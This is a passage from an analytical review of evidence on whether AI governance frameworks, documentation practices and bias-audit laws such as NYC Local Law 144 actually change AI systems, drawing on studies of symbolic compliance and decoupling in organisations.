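A datasheet is a document that answers a standard set of questions about a data set, such as why and how people collected it, what it contains and which uses it suits. *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020) reports one of the few experiments on whether datasheets help their readers. Boyd asked machine learning engineers to think aloud while working on a task with unfamiliar face recognition data, and gave only some of them a datasheet. Those with a datasheet noticed ethical problems earlier and more often, and relied on it heavily to understand those problems.

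Boyd observed engineers at work and had a comparison group, which makes the experiment better evidence than an opinion survey. Winecoff and Bogen add in their review that engineers without a datasheet often recognised similar concerns once the researcher prompted them. But noticing and understanding a problem does not fix it, and engineers in both groups struggled to turn their concerns into concrete plans. A well-timed question may therefore have some of the same benefit as a datasheet, but neither is enough to tell an engineer what to do next.

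More specific documentation can come closer to practical design guidance. Lucaj and colleagues filled in their templates for several real systems, including an online retailer's model for finding the outline of a customer's body in photographs, which was part of a system for recommending clothing sizes. According to the completed template, the model performed well regardless of gender and skin tone, but measurably less well for some body shapes. Even for those, the average error was smaller than the typical error of a trained person taking measurements. Small errors can grow as they pass through the rest of a system, so a developer reading this has good reason to test the complete product on customers with those body shapes.

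Such a document identifies the group at risk, gives the size of the error and indicates what to test next. A statement like "The model may contain bias" would do none of these. The knowledge came from other researchers' earlier evaluations of the model rather than from the template, and without those tests the same section would have contained little. Lucaj and colleagues did not observe whether another team read the document and tested its product differently.

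Documentation can be detailed without giving engineers specific guidance. Seven of the 15 people interviewed about the templates worried that covering every task in a system's life would overwhelm someone working on only one of them. Two developers did not see why they should document hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training a model. Lucaj and colleagues had to explain that these settings can affect how a model treats different groups. In lending, for example, settings chosen only to improve overall accuracy might lead a model to approve fewer applicants from groups that lenders have often rejected in the past. Developers who don't understand this will probably just copy the numbers into the form, when they could be comparing approval rates under several settings. The researchers responded by adding examples and explanations to the templates.

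Some of Madaio and colleagues' participants feared that a checklist with fixed thresholds would be easy to game, and that managers would reward teams for appearing to do the right thing. The researchers therefore left thresholds out of their checklist. They instead direct teams to "define fairness criteria" and to scrutinise the system for possible harms, hoping to start a conversation.

That is a sensible choice for a list that has to cover chatbots, search engines and medical software, but it leaves the hardest part to the team. A conversation about fairness at the hiring company could end with everyone agreeing that the issue is important and nobody changing the software. It is more useful if it ends with a written limit for this product and the name of the person who will check it. A later study, Madaio, Chen and colleagues' *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, looks at how practitioners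 adapt the checklist to their own products. It starts from the problem that general-purpose resources can be too vague or too far from a team's work to use.

Madaio and colleagues describe a similar problem in aviation, where aircraft manufacturers wrote checklists that airlines seldom adapted to their own procedures. Pilots skipped or combined items that seemed redundant, and they missed critical actions. A series of crashes in the 1980s led researchers to study how crews actually used the lists.

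### Who reads it and who keeps it up to date

The engineer who writes documentation is often not the person who benefits from it, which Winecoff and Bogen see as one reason it is often poor. Practitioners told researchers that writing it well counted for less in evaluations and promotions than building products. Under time pressure, they sometimes left questions blank or reused text about a different system. One study in Winecoff and Bogen's review found that fewer than 30% of public model cards contained any evaluation results, although a model's performance is among the first things another developer needs to know.

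Suppose an engineer at the hiring company takes eight hours to describe how the software prepares its data, and another hour each month to keep the description current, for a total of 20 hours in the first year. If six colleagues each save five hours by reading it, the company has a net gain of ten hours. The engineer, however, has lost 20 hours and could reasonably consider the task a waste of time. If the engineer skips the updates, the work takes only eight hours. But if the outdated description then misleads two of the six readers, and each wastes ten hours, their losses cancel out the 20 hours that the other four save, leaving the company eight hours behind. The example is invented, but it illustrates why a manager should not ask only a document's author whether to keep it, and why a document that no one maintains may be worse than none.

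Documentation is easier to maintain when the work is divided. Lucaj and colleagues use separate templates for data, models and applications, so that the people responsible for each can describe what they know and refer to the other documents for the rest. Eight of the 15 interviewees still worried about duplicated information, which someone would have to correct in several places after every change. The researchers marked the fields that should come from another document, and they recommend keeping the files under version control alongside the code. They admit that documentation this thorough takes a lot of time and may be too much to maintain.

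The readers may also want different things. An engineer wants to know what will break, while a compliance officer wants to know which rule applies and what shows that the company met it. In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) tried to serve both by designing a template with 14 practitioners and six compliance experts. They then filled it in for a real use of AI at a large technology company, using practitioners' answers that compliance experts reviewed. They showed the completed report to eight practitioners and five compliance experts, alongside a report based on a generic template for comparison.

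Involving both engineers and lawyers from the start makes it more likely that a lawyer will understand an engineer's answer. It could also have prevented the confusion one of Wang and Groth's interviewees described, in which the data team and the lawyers each thought the other was reviewing certain procedures. But comparing two finished reports can only test how well they inform their readers. To learn whether the assessment improves a system, researchers would have to give it to a team that was still deciding what to build.

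Sometimes the most useful thing in a document is the name of someone to ask. Winecoff and Bogen found that many practitioners skim the existing documentation and then arrange a meeting. Designers often prefer to talk to data scientists directly, and a short record can prepare them to ask better questions. When a company builds on another firm's model, as the start-up did, its engineers may have no one to call, so they need fuller documentation than colleagues of the model's developers would.

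In 2024, Winecoff and Bogen found limited direct evidence linking documentation to better governance. Only eight of the 37 proposals they reviewed came with evidence from practitioners or from documents in use. More recently, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos traced how the wording of a law led to hours of work for a team and, in one case, a working tool. Wang and Groth described where gaps appear in the evidence trail inside larger companies. None of these researchers compared similar teams with and without a documentation duty, so they cannot show that such a duty led to better systems.

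### Records that are not for engineers

Technical documentation is meant to help outsiders as well as engineers. Companies have a duty to keep it partly so that outsiders do not have to take their word about their own products. Whether developers find the file useful does not show whether it serves that purpose. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos state that overseeing self-interested organisations requires evidence, and they do not argue that the requirements their participants disliked are unnecessary.

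The Center for Democracy and Technology made a similar case in comments on NIST's draft standard for public documentation. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, records of how companies collect data, train models and deploy systems help researchers, regulators and the public examine the effects of AI. Partnership on AI's *Shaping AI Transparency Processes with NIST* (2026) points out that companies deploying AI will also depend on documentation from their suppliers to meet their own legal duties. A hospital that buys the hiring software cannot look inside it, so the documentation that its developers spend eight hours on, with no benefit to themselves, may be the hospital's only way to learn about the problem with employment gaps.

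Outside pressure can also give engineers time for work they already think is worthwhile. Most of Wang and Groth's interviewees said that audits, legal obligations and fear of fines drove their work on data quality and compliance. Winecoff and Bogen found that companies typically do not prioritise documentation unless regulation or a client requires it. If legislators dropped every duty that developers ranked low, some records that later engineers need would probably disappear.

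Engineers' opinions of the documentation affect how much outsiders can learn from it. Developers who think a form is pointless will fill it in quickly and late, perhaps with text from the last project. A log that the team uses every week to trace customers' errors is more trustworthy, because the developers would notice if it stopped working. Regulators therefore have a practical reason to prefer evidence that engineers also use, when it covers what they need to know.

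Records required by law do not always help engineers. The start-up's monitoring tool records which customer organisation used the system, which is enough for debugging. For certain high-risk systems, Article 12 of the EU AI Act also requires the log to identify the people who checked the results. Adding this would mean changing how users log in and might conflict with their privacy, and it would not help the developers find bugs. But someone investigating why a human reviewer approved a harmful decision would need to know who the reviewer was.

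## Why can a company adopt a framework without changing its systems?

The start-up with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate had a risk management system that its developers hardly knew about. Such a gap can arise without anyone being dishonest. Sociologists and legal scholars have tried to explain similar gaps since the 1970s, mostly by studying schools, employers and privacy departments rather than AI companies. Other researchers have found that formal rules can give committed staff the influence they need to change a company.

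### Decoupling

A company's formal structure consists of its departments, job titles, policies and procedures. The usual theory was that organisations build such structures to coordinate their work. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) proposed that organisations also build them because governments, courts, professions and customers expect them to. An organisation with the expected structures seems legitimate and finds it easier to attract resources and survive, whether or not the structures improve its work.

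These structures often fit the work badly. The rules are general but each job is different, and rules from different sources can conflict. Managers who enforced them all would disrupt the work, and managers who checked compliance closely would mostly record failures. Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations avoid this problem by decoupling. They keep the formal structure, let staff work in their own way, and assume that everyone is acting competently and in good faith. They also choose goals they can easily meet. For example, a hospital might count the patients it treats but avoid collecting data on how many it cures.

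At the hiring company, a compliance officer might complete each impact assessment after a short talk with an engineer, who then goes back to testing the software as before. Both employees have done their jobs, and the company can report that it has assessed every product, but the assessments have had no effect on the software.

Meyer and Rowan expect a closer link between structure and work where outsiders can easily judge the product. They contrast cars, which customers and governments can inspect one by one, with high school graduates, whose education is much harder to evaluate. By this reasoning, decoupling is less likely with dictation software, whose users see mistakes within seconds, than with hiring software. The hospital can see how the people it hires perform, but it never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. Decoupling may therefore be most common where harm is hardest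 to see, which is also where a formal process for finding it is most needed.

The theory explains how a gap between the framework a company adopts and its systems can last for years without anyone lying, but Meyer and Rowan did not measure how often this happens. They also point out that organisations and outsiders can make a product easier or harder to inspect. If customers required error rates for each group of applicants, for example, hiring software would become a little easier to inspect.

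### Symbolic compliance and the courts

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how employers responded when the United States banned discrimination at work in 1964. The law was vague about what employers had to do. Many created anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices, which showed that they were paying attention to the law. Some of these structures worked, but others were largely symbolic, such as an office with no authority over hiring. Edelman argued that lawyers and judges then began to treat the structures as evidence of compliance, so employers helped to define the law that was supposed to constrain them. She called this process legal endogeneity.

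Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the idea in *When organizations rule*, using a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions about employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They looked for deference, which occurs when a judge infers that an employer did not discriminate because it has a policy or procedure, without seriously examining whether that policy or procedure works. Deference became more common over time. It was most likely when employees had little power and when judges had to rule on something they could not observe, such as an employer's motives.

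In a 2000 case, an employee accused a supervisor of harassment, and the employer pointed to its complaints procedure. Employees were supposed to complain first to their immediate supervisor, who was the alleged harasser, and the procedure did not protect them from retaliation. The court acknowledged these flaws but deferred to the procedure and ruled for the employer, stating that "any reasonable policy will do".

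Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, used the same sample to study who won. They estimated how the odds of an employee winning at least part of a case changed with each structure to which the judge deferred, after accounting for the type of case, the judge's politics and other factors. The coefficient was about −1.10, which converts to an odds ratio of

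e^(−1.10) ≈ 0.33

The employee's odds were therefore about two-thirds lower for each such structure. An employee with an otherwise even chance of winning would have about a 25% chance. The coefficient for a structure that the judge had examined and found adequate was almost the same, at −1.19, so an untested policy helped an employer in court about as much as one that had passed scrutiny.

This does not prove that deference decided the cases. Judges may have reached a verdict first and cited the policy afterwards, or employers with policies may have had stronger cases in ways the researchers could not measure. Krieger and colleagues have evidence against the first possibility. The association was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. It also held in rulings on employers' requests to end a case before trial, when judges are not allowed to draw inferences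 against the employee. Either way, an employer who reads these opinions will learn that having a policy helps in court, even if the policy doesn't work.

Nobody has done a comparable study of AI cases. Courts may have less reason to defer to an AI company's paperwork than to an employer's, because they can have someone test the software but cannot test a manager's motives. But a legislature can make this irrelevant with a safe harbour that protects any company with a suitable policy. The law would then treat having a policy as evidence of compliance, which is what Edelman criticised judges for doing.

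### Auditors and the fear of blame

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, argues in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often inspect an organisation's system for controlling its work instead of the work itself. Organisations then put effort into being easy to audit. A separate compliance office may deal with the auditors while everyone else works as before, which is decoupling again. Alternatively, the audit may reshape the work, which Power calls colonisation. At the hiring company, the framework might make the engineers' work worse by leading them to drop informal talks with recruiters, which sometimes reveal misuse, and spend the time on a test that produces a neat certificate.

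Power's *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004) distinguishes the primary risks that experts are supposed to manage from secondary risks to their own reputations. As outsiders hold experts more accountable, they spend more effort protecting themselves and become less willing to give a frank judgement. Suppose a manager asks an engineer whether the hiring software is ready. The most useful answer might be "Probably, but I'm worried about how it handles nurses." It is safer for the engineer to list the tests the software has passed.

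Power's argument is plausible but hard to test, because a careful report and a defensive one can look the same. Self-protection can also make people more careful, since a manager who expects blame for any harm has good reason to prevent it. The problem is worse when organisations blame people for skipping a procedure but excuse harm that occurs after they followed it.

### Privacy work in technology companies

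The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to protect the people whose data they use, partly by assessing the risks to those people. Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, argues that companies comply with many of these duties only symbolically. Because terms such as privacy "by design" are unclear, companies can settle on a convenient meaning before any court rules on them. Waldman also describes privacy staff, lawyers and consultants who present the law to executives mainly as a source of risk to the company.

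Waldman discussed this with a small group of privacy professionals and lawyers at industry conferences in 2017 and 2018. All knew that the GDPR addressed risks to individuals. But a company lawyer said that many programmes were "more based on organizational risks", such as fines, lawsuits and bad publicity, and a partner at a large law firm agreed. This is close to what Power predicted, although the staff are protecting the company as well as themselves.

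Risk to users and the risk of fines can lead a company to different decisions under the same rule. The GDPR requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need. A company that wants to protect its users will look for the least data its product can work with, while one worried only about fines will ask how much it can defend collecting.

Waldman's evidence is limited because much of it comes from trade journals, webinars and law firms' training events, which would probably emphasise the company's risks whatever privacy staff did at work. Waldman also concedes that many companies take their privacy structures seriously, and that the threat of a fine of 4% of global revenue can lead executives to prioritise privacy.

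Waldman's later book, *Industry Unbound*, draws on dozens of interviews with engineers and privacy professionals. According to a review in Jotwell, an online law journal, it describes how companies limit the influence of employees who care about privacy and redirect their work towards extracting data. Daniel Solove, a privacy law scholar who interviewed Waldman for the blog TeachPrivacy, thinks corporate privacy programmes are generally good, but that Waldman's criticisms need an answer.

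### Open-ended rules can give staff influence

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, studied the same profession and reached a much more hopeful conclusion. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, they interviewed American chief privacy officers whose peers had identified them as leaders in the field. Bamberger and Mulligan largely agreed with critics that American privacy statutes were weak and incomplete, but companies had begun to invest heavily in privacy anyway. The officers had also moved beyond notices and consent forms towards the more substantive goal of not violating consumers' expectations.

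Bamberger and Mulligan attribute this partly to the Federal Trade Commission, which had become an active privacy regulator, and partly to pressure from advocates, the press and the market. *Privacy in Europe* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2013) explains that state laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches also helped.

Vague rules can strengthen a privacy officer's position. If a law requires only a consent box, a lawyer can draft the text without involving the engineers. But if the law forbids companies to treat consumers unfairly, someone has to judge each product, and that person needs to know what the engineers are planning. A privacy officer can tell executives that nobody knows exactly what the regulator will object to, so it is safer to involve the privacy team before the design is settled.

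The project eventually covered the United States, Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom, with almost one hundred interviews of privacy officers, regulators and other professionals. According to Mulligan and Bamberger's *The Modern Privacy Function*, privacy officers had the most power in Germany and the United States, even though the two countries regulate privacy very differently. Both countries had more ambiguous regulation, according to the summary of the book *Privacy on the Ground*. Companies in France and Spain, where the rules were more detailed, relied more on compliance processes and did less to build privacy into everyday work. In Spain, this focus on compliance frustrated attempts to integrate privacy into the rest of the firm, although high-tech companies were starting to do more.

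Waldman argues that vague rules allow empty compliance, while Bamberger and Mulligan argue that they give committed professionals room to act. Both could be right about different companies. Bamberger and Mulligan deliberately interviewed leading American privacy officers, so their findings may show what is possible more than what is typical. They also compared only a few countries, which differ in much more than the vagueness of their laws. A powerful privacy officer is only a means to better privacy, and interviews cannot establish how much less data a company collected because of one.

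A vague rule gives power to whoever interprets it, so its effect depends largely on that person's position and on outside pressure. The American privacy officers whom Bamberger and Mulligan describe could point to a regulator that brought cases and to laws that exposed failures. The NIST AI RMF is just as open to interpretation, but NIST does not enforce it, so an AI risk officer who cites it has to rely on customers, lawsuits or the chief executive's goodwill. Article 9 of the EU AI Act will combine vague terms with the threat of fines, which is closer to the privacy officers' situation.

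### Empty policies can become useful

Another argument for formal structures that seem to do nothing is that a written policy sets a standard people can later use against the company, whatever its managers intended when they adopted it.

In a 1986 case that Krieger and colleagues describe, a woman sued Mississippi Power & Light for denying her a promotion because of her sex. The company said its policy against nepotism ruled out the promotion because she was married to another employee. The court read the policy and checked how the company had used it. The promotion would not have broken the policy's terms, the company had not applied it to many men whose wives worked there, and nobody had mentioned it to her until she complained. She won, but the company's excuse would have been harder to disprove without a written policy and a record of past decisions.

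Employees can use a policy in the same way. An engineer at the hiring company who wants to delay a release has a stronger case if the company has already promised to test every release for fairness. Meyer and Rowan also observe that people who publicly support a formal structure often commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes.

But someone has to compare the policy with what the company did. In the harassment case, the court accepted the procedure even though its faults were obvious from the procedure itself. The policy also has to be specific enough for the company to break it. According to *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an article about Edelman's work, it is still an open question which conditions make symbolic structures effective.

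### A simulation of the NIST AI RMF in a lending company

Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, looked for the point at which the NIST AI RMF stops having an effect inside a company. They ran a simulation and did not observe real firms or employees. The language model GPT-5.5 played four roles at a consumer lender, and a language model also scored the answers.

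The roles were a top executive, a line executive in charge of a business area, a middle manager, and a system owner responsible for the AI system. Each role had to apply the framework to two systems, a conventional machine learning model that scores loan risk and a copilot, which is a language model assistant for the underwriters who decide on loan applications. Each role also faced three problems: a borderline rejection with a weak justification, an apparent disparity affecting a legally protected group, and underwriters who had drifted from the intended process and relied too much on the system. Five answers for every combination made 120 in total (4 × 2 × 3 × 5).

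All 120 received full marks for understanding the role, turning the framework into suitable tasks and identifying who was responsible for what. Their marks differed on whether the work would reach someone with the authority to act and come back as a decision staff could carry out. The scorer also judged whether the work created "governance value", meaning it improved the company's ability to notice problems, make decisions or correct mistakes.

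| Simulated role | Applied the framework locally | Connected to authority | Created governance value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top executive | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Line executive | 30 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Middle manager | 30 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| System owner | 30 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 |

The executives had the power to stop a system or pay for repairs, though not necessarily better reasoning. The system owners were closest to the system's daily use but mostly lacked that power. Simons and Broniatowski argue that in real companies, too, the people who see a fault first often can't fix it, and those who can don't know the details.

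Only 22 of the 120 answers gave a concrete way the work would plausibly reduce the likelihood or impact of harm, 17 for the scoring model and 5 for the copilot. The copilot did slightly better on governance value, with 30 of its 60 answers against 27 for the scoring model, so the difference arose at the final step.

Simons and Broniatowski attribute this to how well the framework fits each system. A company using a loan-scoring model has obvious things to check and adjust, including the scores, the approval threshold, the reasons given for rejections, and the cases in which staff overrule the model. If the model rejects too many reliable borrowers from one group, engineers can retrain it or managers can change the threshold. The scorer judged the framework to fully fit the scoring model in all 60 answers.

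It found a full fit in only 33 of the 60 answers about the copilot, because much of the copilot's risk comes from how people use it. Suppose the copilot summarises each loan application, and tests show that 98% of its summaries contain no errors. Underwriters who once spent twenty minutes on a file now spend three, and seldom look beyond the summary. When a summary opens with an applicant's irregular income, they are more likely to reject the loan, even though every sentence is true. No test of the model's accuracy would reveal this. Giving underwriters more time or making them read the file first might fix the problem, but the copilot's engineers cannot order either change.

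Noticing a problem was not enough to earn full marks for reducing its risk. When the problem was underwriters relying too much on the copilot, 16 of the 20 answers showed a full fit between the framework and the system, but none received full marks for reducing risk.

These numbers are weak evidence of how often real companies fail. The marking scheme required a connection to authority, and the prompts gave executives more authority than system owners, so the differences between roles partly follow from the study's design. The scores for governance value and connection to authority were also closely related, as Simons and Broniatowski acknowledge, so they shouldn't be counted as separate findings. No human checked whether the marks were reasonable. The simulated employees also had a clearer idea of who was responsible for what than real employees often have, but a real system owner can persuade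 a colleague or keep raising a problem for months. The study is most useful as a detailed hypothesis that researchers could test in real companies.

### Signs of symbolic and substantive adoption

Companies have policies whether they adopt a framework symbolically or substantively, so following individual problems from discovery to resolution is more informative. Suppose an outsider picks 20 closed entries at random from the hiring company's risk register. Fourteen ended with a revised document or a training session, four with a decision to accept the risk, and two with a change to the software. This alone doesn't show that the adoption was symbolic, since some risks need only better instructions. But if several of the 14 concerned wrongful rejections and nobody repeated the test afterwards, the company was probably closing entries without solving the problems.

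In a company that takes the process seriously, the person who accepted each of the four risks had the authority to refuse, knew the size of the problem and gave a reason. If the same manager approved all four within minutes of receiving them, the approval was probably a formality.

The wording of entries in a risk register can show whose risk the company is managing. "Possible complaint from a regulator" describes a risk to the company, while "Rejects 15% of suitable nurses with employment gaps" describes harm to applicants. A good register may contain both kinds of entry, but one with only the first kind supports Power's and Waldman's suspicions.

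It also helps to ask what the system owner can do immediately after discovering a serious fault. The owner might be able to suspend the software or reach someone who can. If the owner can only add the fault to the agenda for next month's committee meeting, the framework has given the owner little beyond a duty to report. For a system like the copilot, the outsider should check whether anyone monitors how employees use it, because accuracy tests may not cover the main risk.

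A record of broken rules is often a good sign. If the hiring company has made 40 releases under a strict testing policy without recording a single exception, delay or failed test, its staff may be unusually careful, or the policy may be too vague to break. More often, people have stopped recording exceptions. A few recorded failures, followed by repairs and new tests, would be more convincing evidence that the company applies its policy.

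Companies could learn to stage some of these signs, for instance by delaying a minor release to show that they are willing to delay releases. Staging is harder if the outsider chooses the cases. A lack of paperwork can also mislead, because a team of five may change the system to fix a fault within an hour of finding it and record nothing.

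## Is there evidence that frameworks change the AI systems that get built?

There is some evidence, but nearly all of it concerns the weakest kind of effect, a change in records. Researchers have counted posted audits, company policies and mentions of the law, which are easier to find than changes to software. A few companies have changed a decision with a rule in mind. Leaving aside release decisions at the leading AI developers, nobody appears to have published a study comparing the systems of companies that adopted the NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or the AI Act's risk process with those of similar companies that did not. The best before-and-after measurements come from public tests of face analysis software, which no framework required.

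### NIST's missing evaluation

In 2023, NIST left measuring its framework's effectiveness to future work and said it would develop metrics with others and share the results broadly. Almost four years later, it does not appear to have published such an evaluation. NIST encourages organisations to check periodically whether the framework has improved their ability to manage risks, but a company that assesses itself has little reason to publish poor results.

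NIST also listed nine benefits that users can expect, including clearly documented outcomes, a better risk culture, more information sharing and greater capacity for testing. One of the nine, an explicit process for deciding whether to deploy a system, would reach the second step of the ladder. None is a fairer or more accurate system, so the hiring company could get all nine benefits and keep selling the same software. Better testing should lead to better software, but evaluators would have to check whether it does.

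NIST has put more work into evaluating AI systems themselves. In its report on a pilot programme called ARIA, NIST (2025) presented a way to combine different kinds of test data about an AI application. A study of the framework could use methods like this to measure outcomes, but it would still need to compare companies that use the framework with companies that don't.

The same gap exists for AI standards in general. In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report written under an agreement with NIST, Lane (2026) notes that no formal or shared method exists for measuring how standards affect innovation and trust. Few of the projects in the main international committee on AI standards have focused on measurement, and none covers the effects of deployed systems on society. In February 2024, NIST's outside advisers recommended that it start a project to define suitable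 metrics. Lane provides only a conceptual outline of a method.

### Tools tested for ease of use

Companies often put a framework into practice with tools such as checklists, model cards and software for measuring bias. Researchers have evaluated many of these tools, but mostly to find out whether people can use them. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined 37 publications about 27 tools. Ten of the tools were software toolkits, six were documents that make a system or its data more transparent, and five were workshop guides or playbooks.

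Berman and colleagues distinguish usability (how easily people can use a tool) from effectiveness (whether using it causes the change its designers want). Only four of the 37 publications they reviewed directly discussed effectiveness. One covered a workshop guide used in a classroom, and another covered a series of pilot workshops.

In a typical evaluation, one person worked alone with the tool on a public data set, such as US census data from 1994. Seven publications included a worked example as part of their evidence, and in three the developers described their own experience of the tool. Participants in one study were told that they were the decision-maker for their team, so they did not have to persuade a manager to act, an obstacle many engineers face.

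Berman and colleagues also noticed a conflict in what tool designers want. The designers try to make tools fit into engineers' existing routines, with little reading and little new code, but the tools exist because those routines weren't producing responsible systems. A tool that doesn't disrupt those routines may be popular for that reason and change very little.

The review is limited because its search ended in December 2022, its sample was chosen for variety, and companies may have run better evaluations without publishing them. Still, the pattern matches research on documentation, in which neither Boyd's datasheet experiment nor Madaio's own fairness checklist study measured a change in a finished system.

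### What developers write about the AI Act

Hugging Face is the largest website for sharing AI models, data sets and demonstration apps, which usually come with a card describing them. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched about 4.2 million of these cards in September 2026, shortly after the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. They found that 1,394 cards, or about one in 3,000, referred to the AI Act.

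In 1,128 of those cards, the owner claimed to comply with the Act, classified the model under it or said who was responsible for complying, often the user. One card had EU users "acknowledge" that the Act applied to what they did with the model. These statements were usually only a sentence or a short paragraph. They focused on who was responsible rather than on how anyone had met a requirement, so a reader could not check them. Nine cards claimed that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. One owner relied on a computing-power threshold that appears in the Commission's non-binding guidelines but not in the Act.

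This evidence concerns the first step of the ladder and doesn't show that developers are ignoring the law. A developer could publish the summary of training data that the Act requires without naming the Act, and the search would miss it. The researchers also left out private repositories and cards in other languages. Free, open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from part of the documentation duty, although their providers still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary. Many other repositories probably hold small models or data sets that the duties for general-purpose models don't cover.

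The 0.033% of cards that mention the Act is not a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many of the 4.2 million should have mentioned it. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also describe a large gap in documented compliance that "requires immediate action", which a count of mentions can't support. Searching cards for relevant content is more informative than searching for mentions of the Act. They cite a 2026 study by Kapitsaki, which found that only 6.8% of 11,682 popular data set cards had a section on bias and limitations.

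The researchers also searched more than 70 million commits, the entries in which developers describe changes to a repository, and found 132 that mentioned the Act. Some describe real work, such as "satisfying EU AI Act audit trail requirements". But the researchers collected only the descriptions, not the code, so they can't tell how much the software changed.

The clearest sign that the Act had affected a decision came from a discussion thread. The owners of Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators, announced that they had deprecated versions 2.0 and 2.1 to consolidate their range of models and to "get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements" under the Act. This reaches the second step of the ladder, because a law seems to have influenced which models a company offers. However, the company might have retired the two old models anyway. The announcement also doesn't show that any model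 became safer, and people who had already downloaded the old versions could keep running them.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 comes closer to measuring systems. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen job applicants has had to hire an independent auditor to test it every year, post a summary of the results and notify applicants. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio:

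impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and does not require the employer to fix anything. An employer could post a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might break another.

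The audits also miss many kinds of unfairness. After retraining, the hiring software selected 21% of applicants with employment gaps and about 30% of the others, a ratio of about 0.69. Auditors would not have to report that ratio, because the law covers only sex, race and ethnicity. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that advocates had asked why the law left out disability and were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure.

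For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for audit reports and notices to applicants in late 2023, as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices across 391 employers. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

The students found no audit for about 95% of employers, but this doesn't show that all of those employers broke the law. Some may not use an automated tool. Others may use one and still fall outside the law, which applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties, depending on how their recruiters use it. Other employers may have been waiting for an auditor,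 or may have posted a report that the students didn't find. Some may have been breaking the law.

Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and outsiders can't check, so the compliance rate is unknown. If the law applied to only 20 of the 267 employers, the 14 posted audits would mean that 70% had complied with the posting rule. If it applied to 200, the figure would be 7%. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

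One employer said it used automated tools elsewhere but avoided them for New York jobs in order to comply. This is a change at the second step, and it altered how the company screened applicants. Counting posted audits would not reveal the change, since an employer that avoids the tools has no audit to post. It is unclear whether those applicants were better off, because the human recruiters may have been more biased than the software.

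Only nine of the 386 posted ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but employers may be withholding poor results. In a companion study, people who work for auditing firms said that many tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Posting a bad ratio can give regulators and rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination case. An employer may decide that it is cheaper not to post and to risk the fine, which is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year for a single continuing violation.

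### Why the audits do not show improvement

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected a larger set of 116 audits, all they could find up to early November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This does not contradict the earlier count, because each audit contains many ratios and only one has to be below 0.8 for the audit to be included in the 53%.

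Even the ratios above 0.8 are uncertain. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their sex or race, and the auditor left them out of the calculation. Suppose the tool in the earlier example also screened 50 women who had not given their sex. If it rejected them all, counting them would lower the selection rate for women to 40/150, or about 27%, and the ratio from 0.8 to 0.53. If it selected them all, counting them would raise the ratio to 1.2.

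Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case, where everyone with missing data belongs to the same group. The figure was 28% when they assumed that applicants with missing data resembled the rest.

Some audits contained little information about the employer that posted them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an audit may include few or none of the employer's own applicants. Auditors may also use test data when there are too few real cases. At least one auditor gave imaginary applicants scores from a random number generator, so the results couldn't show how the tool treats anyone.

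Gerchick and colleagues also found 2024 versions of 13 of the 2023 reports. These pairs are the closest thing New York has to before-and-after measurements of the tools' fairness, but the reports often lacked a version number or any other sign of whether the software had changed. Some second reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the first, while others added new data. A higher ratio could therefore mean a better tool, different applicants or a different way of choosing the sample.

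Weak enforcement makes the law even harder to judge. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The agency relied on complaints to find violations, but when the staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the agency.

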